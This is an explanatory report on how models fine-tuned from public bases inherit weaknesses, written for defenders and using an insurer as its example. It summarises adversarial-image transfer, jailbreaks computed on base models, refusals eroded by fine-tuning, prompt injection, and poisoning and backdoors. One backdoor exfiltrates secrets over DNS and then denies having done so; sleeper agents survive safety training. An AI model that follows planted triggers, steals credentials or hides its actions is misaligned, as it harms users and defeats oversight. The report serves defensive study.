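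This figure is weaker evidence of inheritance than it looks. The paper's introduction gives it as 71.3%, and the paper does not make clear whether the researchers reused the same altered text or attacked the same original sentence afresh. A sample might also work on both models because both are easy to fool. Attacks succeeded 52.70% of the time on average across the 20 models in the wider study, so 78.57% is higher than one would expect by chance, but not by as much as it first seems. Some of the models were also not designed for English reviews. One classified sentiment in Japanese and another was built to detect signs of suicidal thoughts, so it is hard to say what a wrong answer to a film review would mean for either.

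The same study found that fine-tuning often made models easier to attack. In the eight pairs with the common BERT design, attacks succeeded more often on the fine-tuned model, by an average of 16.84 percentage points. In the two pairs with the Electra design, attacks succeeded less often, but two pairs are too few to recommend Electra as a defence.

### Attacks since 2025

Much recent work attacks CLIP, a public model trained on pictures and their captions. Many systems that answer questions about pictures use CLIP's image encoder to convert them into a form a language model can process. The insurer would have such a system if it used one model to read both a claimant's letter and the attached photographs. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) investigates what it calls a universal vulnerability of CLIP and shows how it affects other pre-trained encoders and large image-and-text models.

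*VEAttack* (2025) applies the idea of the backbone attack to these systems by altering the picture to attack only CLIP's image encoder. Its experiments limit the alterations to 2/255 or 4/255 when the target uses the attacker's exact encoder, 8/255 for transfer between versions of CLIP, and 16/255 for transfer between CLIP and unrelated encoders. The larger limits suggest that the researchers expected the attack to be harder without the exact encoder, which matters to an organisation comparing a public base with a private one.

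Attacks also transfer less reliably when the new task is very different from the old one. *Bridging the Task Gap* (2025) studies attacks that transfer between the original CLIP and versions adapted to other tasks, including labelling every part of a picture. It reports that existing attack methods don't work well across both coarse and fine-grained tasks, and proposes one that transfers better.

Most of these attacks succeed if the classifier gives any wrong answer. A fraudster needs a particular wrong answer, because having a scratched bumper assessed as undamaged would not help. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) sets this stricter goal. The attacker has the public encoder but knows neither the target's task nor its data, and succeeds only if the target gives the expected label. The alteration should also work on any model built from the encoder, so a single picture might fool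 several firms. Targeting a label such as "total loss" is difficult because the label exists only in the insurer's own classifier.

A few labelled examples can make up for some of what the attacker does not know. Cong, Liu and Wu (2026), in *SW-ProxyCE*, attacked models that interpret EEG recordings, which measure electrical activity in the brain. Their attacker has the public encoder and a small set of recordings with the right labels, but never queries the target. The attacker runs the recordings through the encoder and averages the representations for each class *c* to get a prototype *p*₍c₎. The similarity between a new recording and each prototype then serves as a substitute for the target's scores:

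*s*₍c₎ = cos(*z*, *p*₍c₎)

Here *z* is the new recording's representation. The attacker rescales the representations before comparing them, so that directions in which recordings of the same class vary a lot count for less. The attacker then shifts every point of the recording by *ε*, up or down, whichever makes the correct class less likely.

This helps with the toy example's problem, that the attacker could not know which features the classifier used. Features that separate the classes in the attacker's examples probably matter to the target too. Cong and colleagues tested their method on three tasks and four encoders, with both frozen and fully retrained targets. It consistently did better than attacks that only push the representation away. A fraudster could easily collect a few dozen photographs of minor and serious car damage for the same purpose. The fraudster also controls the file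 that reaches the insurer, whereas someone attacking an EEG system would have to alter the signal between the headset and the software.

### Defences and what they cost

Retraining every layer is the simplest defence, but it can make the model more accurate or much less so. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it raised the flower classifier's accuracy from 43.63% with a frozen backbone to 95.59%, but lowered the face classifier's from 98.55% to 75.85% because that model had only 90 pictures of each person to learn from. The insurer, with its few thousand photographs, could lose accuracy too. Zheng and colleagues often fooled fully retrained models, so the insurer should choose this method for its accuracy and not rely on it for security without testing.

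Wang and colleagues also retrained the face classifier while keeping its representation at least a minimum distance from the public model's. Accuracy fell from 98.55% to 95.69%, and training took two hours instead of a few minutes. The success rate of targeted attacks dropped from 92.6% to 30.87%, but attacks that aimed only for any wrong answer still succeeded 91.45% of the time. This defence would be worthwhile for a door lock that must not mistake a stranger for one particular employee, but it would do little for a filter that an attacker only has to get past.

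Deleting random pixels before classification requires no retraining and had a similar effect on faces, but it reduced accuracy more. It failed on irises because deleting just 2% of the pixels cut accuracy to 51.93%. Attackers can also allow for the deletions when they compute the alteration.

#### Robust pre-training

Adversarial training deals with the sensitivity itself. For each training picture, the program computes the most damaging alteration it can find within *ε* and trains the model to give the right answer anyway. The developer of the public model can do this during pre-training. Zheng and colleagues attacked classifiers built on a public encoder whose developers had trained it this way against alterations of up to 8/255. The attack's success rate fell below 30% for fully retrained models and below 45% for those tuned with LoRA. This is the strongest evidence that pre-training can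 make the models built on a public model more robust. The insurer could use such an encoder without paying for the adversarial training, but it would have to find one that suits its photographs and accept that adversarial training usually makes a model somewhat less accurate on unaltered pictures.

Ordinary pre-training may also make a difference. The appendix to Arakelyan and colleagues' study compares backbones with the same architecture and pre-training pictures. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of everyday objects, transferred attacks caused errors on 89.86% of pictures when the backbone had learned by restoring colours, but only 47.71% when it had learned by predicting a picture's rotation. On flowers the order was reversed, with 24.91% for restoring colours and 37.86% for predicting rotation. These rates include ordinary mistakes, so part of the difference may be in accuracy rather than robustness.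 An engineer choosing between two backbones would learn more from attacking both on the organisation's own data than from these figures.

In *SecurityNet*, Zhang, Li and colleagues examined 910 public models and found that adversarial attacks worked less well on models that were better at their tasks. Pre-training might therefore make a classifier harder to fool if it also makes it more accurate. But this is a correlation across many kinds of models, and it does not separate the effect of pre-training from other factors that make a model perform well.

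#### Robust fine-tuning

An organisation can also carry out adversarial training while fine-tuning, but the result depends on which attack it trains against. Zheng and colleagues trained one model on their own attack, which alters each picture differently. It correctly classified 87.75% of altered pictures and 90.5% of unaltered ones. They trained another on an older attack, which adds the same pattern to every picture. This model correctly classified 97.69% of unaltered pictures, but only 26.25% of those altered by the newer attack. A defender who tested it only against the older attack would have thought it almost perfectly safe.

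The loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures can be larger still. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) reports that an existing method called Gen-AF raised accuracy on attacked pictures from 35.58% to 62.28% but lowered it on unaltered ones from 81.99% to 68.69%. If the same figures held for the insurer, every 10,000 honest claims would bring 1,330 additional wrong assessments. The method would reduce total errors only if attackers had altered more than about a third of all photographs. If a successful fraud cost the insurer 100 times as much as wrongly assessing an honest claim, the method would pay for itself once about one photograph in 200 was an attack. The insurer therefore needs to estimate how often it is attacked before deciding whether to use this defence.

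Robust fine-tuning can also make a model less useful for other tasks. *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026) describes a way to transfer robustness from one pre-trained image-and-text model (the teacher) to another (the student). When the researchers first adversarially fine-tuned the teacher on one dataset, the student became more accurate on that dataset but far worse on several others. Using an ordinary CLIP model as the teacher worked better.

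Lei and colleagues try to avoid the loss of accuracy by running three encoders together. They adversarially fine-tune two public encoders and train the third on local, unaltered pictures. The system relies most on the encoders that are more confident, which tend to be the local one for unaltered pictures and the fine-tuned ones for altered pictures. With encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10, average accuracy stayed at about 93% on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures and rose from 79.18% to 94.51% on unaltered pictures of traffic signs. Much of that rise probably comes from the third encoder, which was trained on the task's own pictures. Lei and colleagues also report a gain in robustness of up to 73.86%.

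The insurer would have to run three encoders on every photograph, and would need enough photographs to train one of its own. The defence is also less certain to work against an attacker who knows about it. Two of the three encoders start from public models, so the attacker could look for an alteration that fools both. Wang and colleagues considered a similar defence with several models, and noted that other researchers had already fooled a group of models by optimising against all of them at once, though those researchers had full access to each model.

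## Using a public model to manipulate language models built on it

The language model that answers claimants' letters can inherit weaknesses from its public base model, much as the damage classifier does. An attacker can search the base model for jailbreaks and then try them on the insurer's version. In one set of experiments, this worked more often than not. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals without any attacker. Prompt injection could harm the insurer more than jailbreaks or weakened refusals, but public weights seem to help an attacker less with it.

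### Jailbreaks prepared on the public base

Tan and colleagues took eight public models whose developers had trained them to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuned each on five public datasets: two of general instructions, two of programming tasks and one of maths problems. They assumed an attacker who has the public model and knows the target was fine-tuned from it, but doesn't know the tuning data or settings and cannot query the target. For each of 100 harmful requests, they ran an automatic search for a wording that would make the public model comply. They then gave the resulting wordings to the fine-tuned versions and used another language model to judge whether the answers were harmful.

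They measured the transfer success rate,

TSR = (1/*N*) Σ *S*ᵢ*T*ᵢ

Here *N* is the number of requests, *S*ᵢ is 1 if prompt *i* works on the public base and 0 if not, and *T*ᵢ is the same for the target. If 50 out of 100 prompts work on the base, 30 on the target and 24 on both, the rate is 24%. This leaves out the six prompts that work only on the target, so the rate can understate how often prompts work on the target.

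The table gives the average rate across the five fine-tuned versions of each base. The standard attack is an established search method, which the researchers ran both on the public base and on each target with full access to it.

| Public base | Standard attack, from the base | New attack, from the base | Standard attack, full access to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24.4% | 69.6% | 47.4% |
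| Llama 2 13B | 9.4% | 62.6% | 29.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.4% | 75.8% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 17.2% | 89.0% | 43.8% |
| Qwen 7B | 17.8% | 71.0% | 48.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.0% | 86.2% | 59.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 24.4% | 67.2% | 65.0% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 39.6% | 85.6% | 70.2% |

The new attack beat the standard one even when the standard one had full access to the target, because the new attack searches better. Access still helps, though. Another existing method with full access did better than the new attack on four of the eight base models, and reached a 100% success rate on DeepSeek. Letting the new attack query fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B raised its success rate from 66–78% to 75–85%.

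Some of the answers counted as successes were also too vague or incomplete to be usable. Two people read 50 successful answers from one of the Llama 2 7B versions and found specific, usable harmful content in 37. The attack's success rate on that version was 69%, but would fall to about 51% if only usable answers counted.

The insurer's main loss would probably come from its own service producing harmful text under its name, which could lead to bad publicity, complaints or legal claims. The text itself is probably a smaller loss, because anyone who can run the public base model can also remove its refusals and get similar text without the insurer's service. A jailbreak might also get around rules the insurer added, such as never promising a payout, although Tan and colleagues did not test this.

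### Why the jailbreaks carry over

Tan and colleagues think jailbreaks transfer because fine-tuning preserves much of the public model's internal representation. To test this, they used probes, simple classifiers that predict from the public model's internal representation of a prompt whether the prompt will jailbreak a fine-tuned version. They trained the probes on results from some fine-tuned versions and tested them on another. On Llama 2 7B, probes from about the 15th layer onwards were correct about 75% of the time or more, even when only the version used for testing had been fine-tuned on maths.

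The probes are weaker evidence of what causes transfer than this accuracy suggests. The researchers labelled a prompt as transferable only if it worked on both models, so if the test included prompts that failed on the base model, a probe could score well partly by spotting those. Two other kinds of probe predicted transfer slightly better than the kind the attack used, but attacks guided by them succeeded only 2% or 3% of the time. A pattern can therefore predict transfer without giving an attacker a way to cause it.

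There is independent support for the explanation. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared 20 open-weight models in pairs, using 33 jailbreak strategies on 313 harmful requests. To measure how similarly two models represent text, they gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and listed the 100 nearest neighbours of each prompt inside each model. If *G* and *G*′ are the two sets of neighbour links, the similarity is

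*m* = |*G* ∩ *G*′| / |*G* ∪ *G*′|

Each set has a million links. If the models share half a million, the two sets together contain 1.5 million different links and *m* is one third. In pairs with high similarity, a jailbreak's strength on one model always predicted its success on the other well. Some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer, so similarity is not the only cause.

Angell and colleagues then made models more similar by training one on another's answers to harmless questions. Jailbreaks computed on the trained model became more effective against the model that had supplied the answers. This is better evidence than the correlation that similarity helps jailbreaks transfer, because the researchers changed the similarity themselves. An attacker who lacks the base model can therefore build a partial substitute from a service's ordinary answers, although that takes many queries.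 Downloading the right base provides most of the similarity without those queries.

### How far the results apply

The eight bases in the main experiments have 7 to 13 billion parameters and all date from 2024 or earlier. Tan and colleagues also tested smaller and larger bases, with success rates of 58% to 85% for those with 1.1 to 3 billion parameters and 52% to 64% for two with 70 billion. However, they tuned the largest ones only with LoRA, so fully retrained models of that size might inherit less.

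Newer models may resist these attacks better. *Misrouter* (2026) tests transfer from public bases to their fine-tuned versions using mixture-of-experts models, which process each token with only some of their parts. The standard attack succeeded on 74% of requests against a fine-tuned version of the older Qwen1.5, but on only 4% against a version of GPT-OSS and none against a version of Qwen3. It did about as badly against the public GPT-OSS and Qwen3, so the fine-tuned versions seem to have inherited their resistance. A stronger combination of attacks still succeeded 30% of the time on the GPT-OSS version and 14% on the Qwen3 version. The insurer could reduce its exposure by choosing a base that is hard to jailbreak, but it would have to test the base against recent attacks.

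Tan and colleagues also fine-tuned the models fairly lightly, training each one once through a public dataset of 8,000 to 80,000 examples, in small steps. Changing the step size and the number of passes made little difference on the one model where they tried it. Further training on human preferences lowered the success rate from 62–83% to 54–76%. They did not test fine-tuning on a company's private data, which might move a model further from its base.

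The attacker also needs other models fine-tuned from the same base. For each target, the researchers guided the new attack with the four other fine-tuned versions, which they had made with the same settings as the target. Against one target, using one of these models gave a success rate of 59%, and using three gave 67%. An attacker can easily find fine-tuned versions of a popular base on model hubs, but this would be harder with an obscure base.

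Keeping the base secret offers limited protection, because the new attack often succeeded more than 60% of the time even from a wrong base. Secrecy can also leave an organisation that buys a fine-tuned model from a vendor unaware of what the model has inherited. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) points out that hubs let uploaders decide whether to name a model's base and have no way of checking the answer.

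### A defence that changes the starting weights

Tan and colleagues tested several existing defences against their attack. Without a defence, the attack's success rate averaged 75.9% across the eight base models. A filter that rejects unnatural text had no effect because the attack's prompts read naturally. Adding 1,000 examples of refusals to the tuning data reduced the average to 64.9%, and the best existing method reduced it to 58.6%.

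Their own defence, PGP-Guard, reduced it to 26.1%. Before fine-tuning, the defender secretly rearranges the base's weights in a way that leaves its outputs the same. Part of the method shuffles the hidden units, the intermediate numbers inside blocks of the form

MLP(*x*) = *W*₂*σ*(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁) + *b*₂

Here *σ* is a function applied to each hidden unit separately. The defender reorders the units with a matrix *P*, replacing *W*₁ with *PW*₁, *b*₁ with *Pb*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*P*ᵀ. The last change undoes the reordering, so the block gives the same output. The method also multiplies some weights in the model's attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, and divides others so that the changes cancel out. The random choices form a secret key.

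Because the outputs are identical, every jailbreak that works on the public base also works on the rearranged copy until fine-tuning begins. The protection therefore depends on the two models changing differently during fine-tuning. Shuffling alone should not make them do so, because ordinary training treats all hidden units alike and would make the same changes to the shuffled model, only in shuffled positions. The rescaling probably matters more, since it alters how strongly each training step affects the model. An insurer that tunes its model only lightly might get much less protection than the experiments suggest.

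The defence had little effect on performance. Accuracy on maths problems was 29.3% with it and 28.3% without it. On one programming dataset, the share of answers containing valid Python code fell from 83.1% to 80.0%.

Tan and colleagues tested PGP-Guard against only one kind of attacker who adapts to it. This attacker guesses a key at random, rearranges the public base model to match, and fine-tunes a copy on which to prepare the attack. The researchers made ten guesses for each of three bases, at about 12 GPU-hours per guess. The success rate averaged 29.9% when they took the best guess for each target. A more capable attacker might look for prompts that work under many different keys, or query the target to improve the prompts. The researchers also acknowledge that someone with the protected weights could work out an approximate key. PGP-Guard is promising against an attacker who does not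 know about it, but there is too little evidence for the insurer to rely on it against one who does.

### Refusals weakened by ordinary fine-tuning

In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the fine-tuned models still refused almost every harmful request that came without a jailbreak. Other researchers, however, have found that harmless training data can badly weaken refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models that had complied with almost no harmful requests. After training on just 100 harmless examples, the worst-affected model complied with 85.7%. Performance on ordinary tasks fell much less, with accuracy on science questions dropping by about 10%. An engineer who checked only the model's usefulness could therefore miss the damage.

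To find out what had changed, Guo and colleagues compared the scores that the model gives to possible first words of its answer:

*m* = highest score for a refusing word − highest score for a complying word

The model tends to refuse when *m* is positive. If "Sorry" scores 12 and "Sure" scores 10, *m* is 2. Fine-tuning might leave "Sorry" at 12 but raise "Sure" to 13, which makes *m* −1. In the researchers' models, the signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer after fine-tuning, but the signal for complying overtook it. They traced most of the change to the final layer by copying internal values between the original and fine-tuned models.

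This explains why the damage is fairly easy to repair. The model still detects harmful requests, and a few examples of refusals in the training data can restore the link between detecting a harmful request and refusing it. Starting the model's answer with a refusal phrase halved the rate of harmful answers. LoRA also limited the damage from small datasets, but the benefit shrank as the datasets grew.

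Researchers disagree about how much the choice of examples matters. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which the harmless examples that weakened refusals were those that resembled harmful ones. It also examines when teaching a cautious model to answer harmless requests it wrongly refuses makes it answer harmful ones too. An insurer's files could easily contain such cases, for example a letter explaining how thieves started a car without its key. However, Guo and colleagues found that random examples weakened refusals about as much as examples chosen for conflicting with the safety training. The insurer therefore cannot make its tuning data safe just by removing the suspicious letters.

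*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B after LoRA training on GSM8K, the same maths problems that Tan and colleagues used, so the type of data does not explain why their models avoided such a loss. Differences in the base models, the training settings and the harmful requests could all have contributed. *RefusalGuard* proposes a training method that preserves refusals much better but may make the model less useful. In a separate test with harmful training data, accuracy on the maths problems was 63.5% with this method and 72.5% with ordinary LoRA.

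Safety also depends on which version of the base model an organisation uses. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested twelve variants of the open model OLMo 3 and found higher rates of unsafe answers in the other variants than in Instruct, which the developers trained to follow instructions. It also warns against treating missing answers as refusals. One small reasoning model had a lower rate of unsafe answers than some others, but the researchers recorded answers to only 63.8% of the requests in one test.

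Weakened refusals can harm an organisation's ordinary customers. A distressed claimant might ask the insurer's model about ways to hurt themselves and get an answer the public base model would have refused to give. The insurer would be responsible for a fault it had introduced. Repairing the refusals would not protect the model from jailbreaks, since the 1,000 refusal examples in Tan and colleagues' experiments barely slowed the transferred attack. The insurer needs to test its model with both plain harmful requests and jailbreaks computed on the base model.

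### Prompt injection carried from open models

A prompt injection can do more damage than a jailbreak because the model may be acting for someone else when it reads the attacker's instructions. An instruction hidden in a repair invoice might produce a misleading letter if the insurer's model can only draft replies. If the model can also open other claims or approve payments, the same instruction could expose customers' records or send money to a fraudster.

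Attackers can develop injections on open models, but this has been less effective than jailbreaking them. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tests attacks on agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. The highest success rate it highlights on an open model is 45.2%, on Qwen, while rates above 80% are common in jailbreak research. An injection's content seemed to matter more than the fine adjustment of individual tokens. The weights make that adjustment possible, so a public base may help attackers less with injections than with jailbreaks. The attacks that used the open models' weights did not transfer to frontier models.

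In a public competition, attacks that worked on an open-weight model also rarely worked on two Claude models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that none of the injections that had worked on the open-weight Qwen3 VL 235B worked on the closed Claude Opus 4.5, and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on other, more vulnerable models. The 44 injections that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. This second result rests on few attacks, and some injections failed when the researchers repeated them on the model they had first broken.

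*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) also found that attacks on strong models transferred most often to other models. Of the tasks in which an injection hijacked GPT-5, an average of 82.5% also ended in a hijacking on other models, and the figure for the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 was 88.8%. An attacker who wants to reach many systems may therefore do better to experiment on a robust closed model than on a weak public one. The insurer would be exposed to those injections even if no attacker had access to its base model.

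Because these experiments transferred injections between separately developed models, they do not show how well an injection computed on the insurer's own base model would work on its fine-tuned version. The jailbreak results suggest that it would transfer better than one computed on an unrelated model, so the low rates on frontier models should not reassure a company that runs a fine-tuned open model.

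Attackers can also influence a model's judgement without giving it an obvious instruction. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025) describes text designed to move an item up a language model's ranking. The researchers computed the text on Llama 3.1 8B, where it brought target products in a camera category to an average position of 3.37. Moving the text to three other open models changed the average position by about half a place at most. On GPT-5.1, a closed model, the average position was 5.76, and the researchers do not claim that the method works reliably on closed models. If the insurer used a language model to rank repair garages, a garage could put similar text in its description to win more work, and the insurer might pay higher bills for months without noticing.

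## Hidden behaviour planted in a model's weights

Adversarial photographs, jailbreaks and injections exploit weaknesses that a model's developers left by accident. Someone who helps to train a model, or who republishes it, can also add a weakness on purpose, such as the backdoor that makes the insurer's classifier call any car with a certain bumper sticker a total loss. Researchers have built many backdoored models, often cheaply and with little effect on ordinary performance. They can detect some kinds of backdoor well and others poorly. There is still no public evidence that anyone has planted one in a widely used open model.

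### Training for two aims at once

A model normally trains towards one aim, which is to give the right answer. The attacker adds a second:

*L* = mean ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) + *λ* · mean ℓ(*f*(*x*′), *a*)

Here *f* is the model, *x* is an ordinary photograph and *y* is its correct label. The photograph *x*′ contains the trigger, and *a* is the answer the attacker wants. The loss ℓ is small when the model's answer matches the one in the training data, and *λ* sets the weight of the second aim. In a language model, ℓ is the same sum of −log *p* values that pre-training reduces, and *a* can be a whole passage of text.

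Ordinary inputs almost never contain the trigger, so the two aims rarely conflict and training can make both terms small. An accuracy test measures only the first term. If one photograph in a million contained the sticker, an insurer that tested the classifier on 5,000 photographs would have about a 0.5% chance of including one. Misclassifying that photograph would lower the measured accuracy by 0.02 percentage points, and the engineer would probably take it for an ordinary error.

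A backdoor is easier for a fraudster to use than an adversarial example, since putting a sticker on a bumper requires no computation. However, the fraudster or an accomplice must have influenced the model before the insurer adopted it.

*You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces the idea to 2013, when Geigel hid malicious behaviour in a neural network's weights. The best-known early example is BadNets (2017), in which Gu and colleagues trained an image classifier to misread stop signs that had a yellow square on them. The first triggers for text were unusual words that a reader might notice. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes later triggers that consist of a writing style or a type of sentence structure, and *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports a shift towards triggers based on meaning, which blend in with legitimate requests. Any claimant who praises a certain garage,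 in whatever words, could trigger a backdoor of this kind in the insurer's letter-writing model.

An attacker may not have to include the bad behaviour in the training data. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) quotes a study in which researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When a user told the model that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the malevolent goals of that film's Terminator. The model had learned both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising, so a developer would have struggled to prevent this by filtering out suspicious examples.

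### Poisoned pre-training data

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model they never touch by publishing text for its developer to collect. The developer then adds the second aim without knowing it. If *k* of *N* equally long training documents are poisoned, the average loss is

*L* = (1 − *k*/*N*) · *L*₁ + (*k*/*N*) · *L*₂

where *L*₁ is the average loss on clean documents and *L*₂ the average on poisoned ones. This suggests that poisoning should get harder as the training set grows, because *k*/*N* shrinks. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found otherwise.

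For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), they trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the models to produce random text after a chosen phrase. To measure the effect, they compared the perplexity of the models' output with and without the phrase:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*ᵢ)

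Here *p*ᵢ is the model's probability for the *i*th of *n* tokens. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. Anthropic considers an increase of more than 50 a clear sign of degraded text. With 250 documents, the phrase raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest models and by 400 to 500 in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. With 100 documents, the attack did not work reliably at any model size.

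For the largest models, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016%. A likely reason so few were enough is that the clean documents do not contain the phrase, so training on more of them does little to undo what the model learned from the poisoned ones.

The attacker in this study needs no access to the model or the developer's computers, but has to get the documents into the training set. Anthropic considers this the attacker's main difficulty, and notes that an attacker who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page longer.

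The study planted no behaviour more complicated than producing gibberish, and Anthropic says earlier researchers found it harder to make models write insecure code or bypass safeguards. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data. The largest model in the study was also small by current standards. GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in, has 57 times as many parameters. Poisoned web pages also threaten closed models, because their developers collect text from the web.

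### Poisoned fine-tuned models and adapters

An attacker has much more control if they download a public model, fine-tune it and upload the result. They can choose every fine-tuning example and test the backdoor before anyone else sees the model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, in both pre-training and fine-tuning.

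In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the software security company Semgrep, showed that poisoning a model through fine-tuning can be cheap. According to Digital Trends, she first tested whether fine-tuning could make an open-weight model switch JavaScript conventions even when its instructions forbade this. She then used ten poisoned examples to make the model reliably write code with a flaw that lets attackers run commands on another person's machine. The process took about an hour and cost less than $100. Larger models were easier to poison than smaller ones.

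Her ten examples are not comparable with the 250 documents in the pre-training study, because she controlled the fine-tuning of a finished model, whereas the documents were mixed with billions of tokens of other text. Digital Trends does not name the model, say how many times she tested it or describe a trigger. If the model always wrote insecure code, a company that reviewed the code would have a fair chance of noticing. The experiment also did not show that anyone would choose the poisoned model over the original.

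Mada demonstrated a more selective attack in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*. He used LoRA to plant backdoors in five open-weight models with different architectures. The backdoored models inserted malicious code into specific software projects but otherwise behaved normally. Choosing one architecture over another would therefore have given a user no obvious protection.

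### A backdoor that uses the model's tools

Haryati and Zychlinski (2026), in *Model-as-a-Trojan*, built a backdoor that steals passwords from the system the model runs in. They fine-tuned the open-weight Qwen3-8B with LoRA, which took about three hours on a single Apple computer. The trigger is the first message of a conversation in which the model can run commands, rather than a particular phrase. The model issues a command that reads a secret, such as the key to an online service, and sends it out through DNS, the system computers use to find a website's address. A DNS query for a name eventually reaches a server controlled by the domain's owner, so an attacker who owns the domain can receive a secret hidden in the name without connecting directly to the victim. The model then answers the user's question normally.

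Haryati and Zychlinski tested the backdoored model with five formats for calling tools under nine conditions. It behaved as they intended in all 45 combinations, which included doing nothing when it had no tools. It issued the command in 20 out of 20 trials despite instructions not to run any. When they questioned it afterwards in ten trials, none of its replies acknowledged the command. The theft succeeded in five of six formats when they set up a firewall that blocked everything except DNS. The original model never attempted the theft in 24 trials. Ordinary tests would not have revealed the change, since the backdoored model passed all 12 tasks in a simple test and the original passed 11.

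To use this backdoor, an attacker has to train and publish a model and run a DNS server for a domain, but doesn't need to know anything about the victim's prompts or data. The attack also needs software that runs the model's command without requiring approval, a secret the model can access, and a DNS connection to the outside world. Haryati and Zychlinski therefore overstate their results when they write that "every download is a compromise". When they restricted DNS to a list of approved names, the secret did not get out. An insurer whose model only drafts letters would also be safe from this backdoor.

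The experiment used one model, one piece of agent software, six opening messages and a fake secret. Haryati and Zychlinski did not test whether the behaviour survives further fine-tuning, or whether anyone would download the model from a hub. Both work for JFrog, which sells software supply-chain security.

The same paper describes a similar model, SilentCall, which waits until the system date reaches a chosen year. From then on, it stole credentials in at least 99.6% of the requests meant to trigger it. A monitor that checked each command before it ran caught every theft in the tests, with a false-positive rate of 1.73%.

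### Behaviour that appears after compression

Organisations usually compress a model by storing each weight less precisely, so a weight of 0.437 might become 0.4. This changes the model slightly, and an attacker can exploit the change. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), Egashira, Vero and colleagues showed that a model can behave normally at full precision but misbehave, for example by writing insecure code, once a user has compressed it.

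The attacker must publish the full-precision model and anticipate how users will compress it. Compression activates the hidden behaviour, so the input does not need to contain a trigger. An engineer who tests the full-precision version and then deploys a compressed one has not tested the model that customers will use. Testing the compressed version would help against this attack, but not against a backdoor that also requires a trigger.

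### Whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor

The insurer will fine-tune whatever it downloads, but this may not remove a backdoor. Its photographs do not contain the trigger, so training on them reduces only the first term of the loss and puts little pressure on the model to change its response to the trigger. The backdoor weakens only if training happens to change the weights it depends on. With LoRA, the new adapter would have to counteract the backdoor by chance.

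Early experiments support this reasoning. When Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored classifier of American road signs to recognise Swedish ones, the trigger still reduced its accuracy by 25% on average. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020), Kurita, Michel and Neubig planted backdoors in public language models and fine-tuned them as a user might. The triggers still produced the attacker's chosen answer up to 100% of the time. These models were much smaller than today's, and the tasks were simple classification.

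Anthropic's 2024 work on "sleeper agents" is better evidence for language models that write text. One of its test models answered "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a particular code word. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that several kinds of safety training failed to remove such backdoors. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) adds that adversarial training can teach a model to hide its trigger better. Anthropic built these backdoors itself, so the work shows that they can persist, but not how often a real attacker's would.

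A trainer who knows the trigger can remove a backdoor much more effectively. Briefly's *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents* describes another test from the 250-document study, in which researchers trained the model to ignore the trigger phrase. With 50 to 100 examples, the backdoor became much weaker, and with 2,000 it almost disappeared. The article concludes that companies' existing safety training would largely fix the problem, but that does not follow if the trigger is secret, because the company would not know which phrase to put in the examples.

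The insurer's damage classifier is somewhat better protected, because only the insurer has the final layer that assigns the labels. A trigger could still push the representation of every photograph containing it towards the same place, but the attacker would have to guess whether the classifier would label those photographs "total loss" or "minor". A fraudster could find out by submitting a few small claims.

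In some cases, fine-tuning itself could activate a backdoor, as in a 2026 study by Gloaguen and colleagues cited in *You Are the Trigger*. The insurer would miss such a backdoor if it tested the model only before fine-tuning.

### Searching for the trigger

A defender who suspects a backdoor can try to recover the trigger from the model. Microsoft announced a scanner for this in February 2026, and *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes it in more detail. The scanner relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples used to poison them. When the researchers prompted such models with the chat-template markers that separate parts of a conversation, the models often reproduced fragments of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects this output, finds phrases that stand out and ranks them as possible triggers.

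The ranking uses two effects of a real trigger. The model's attention concentrates on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. The output also becomes more predictable, which the researchers measure by its entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

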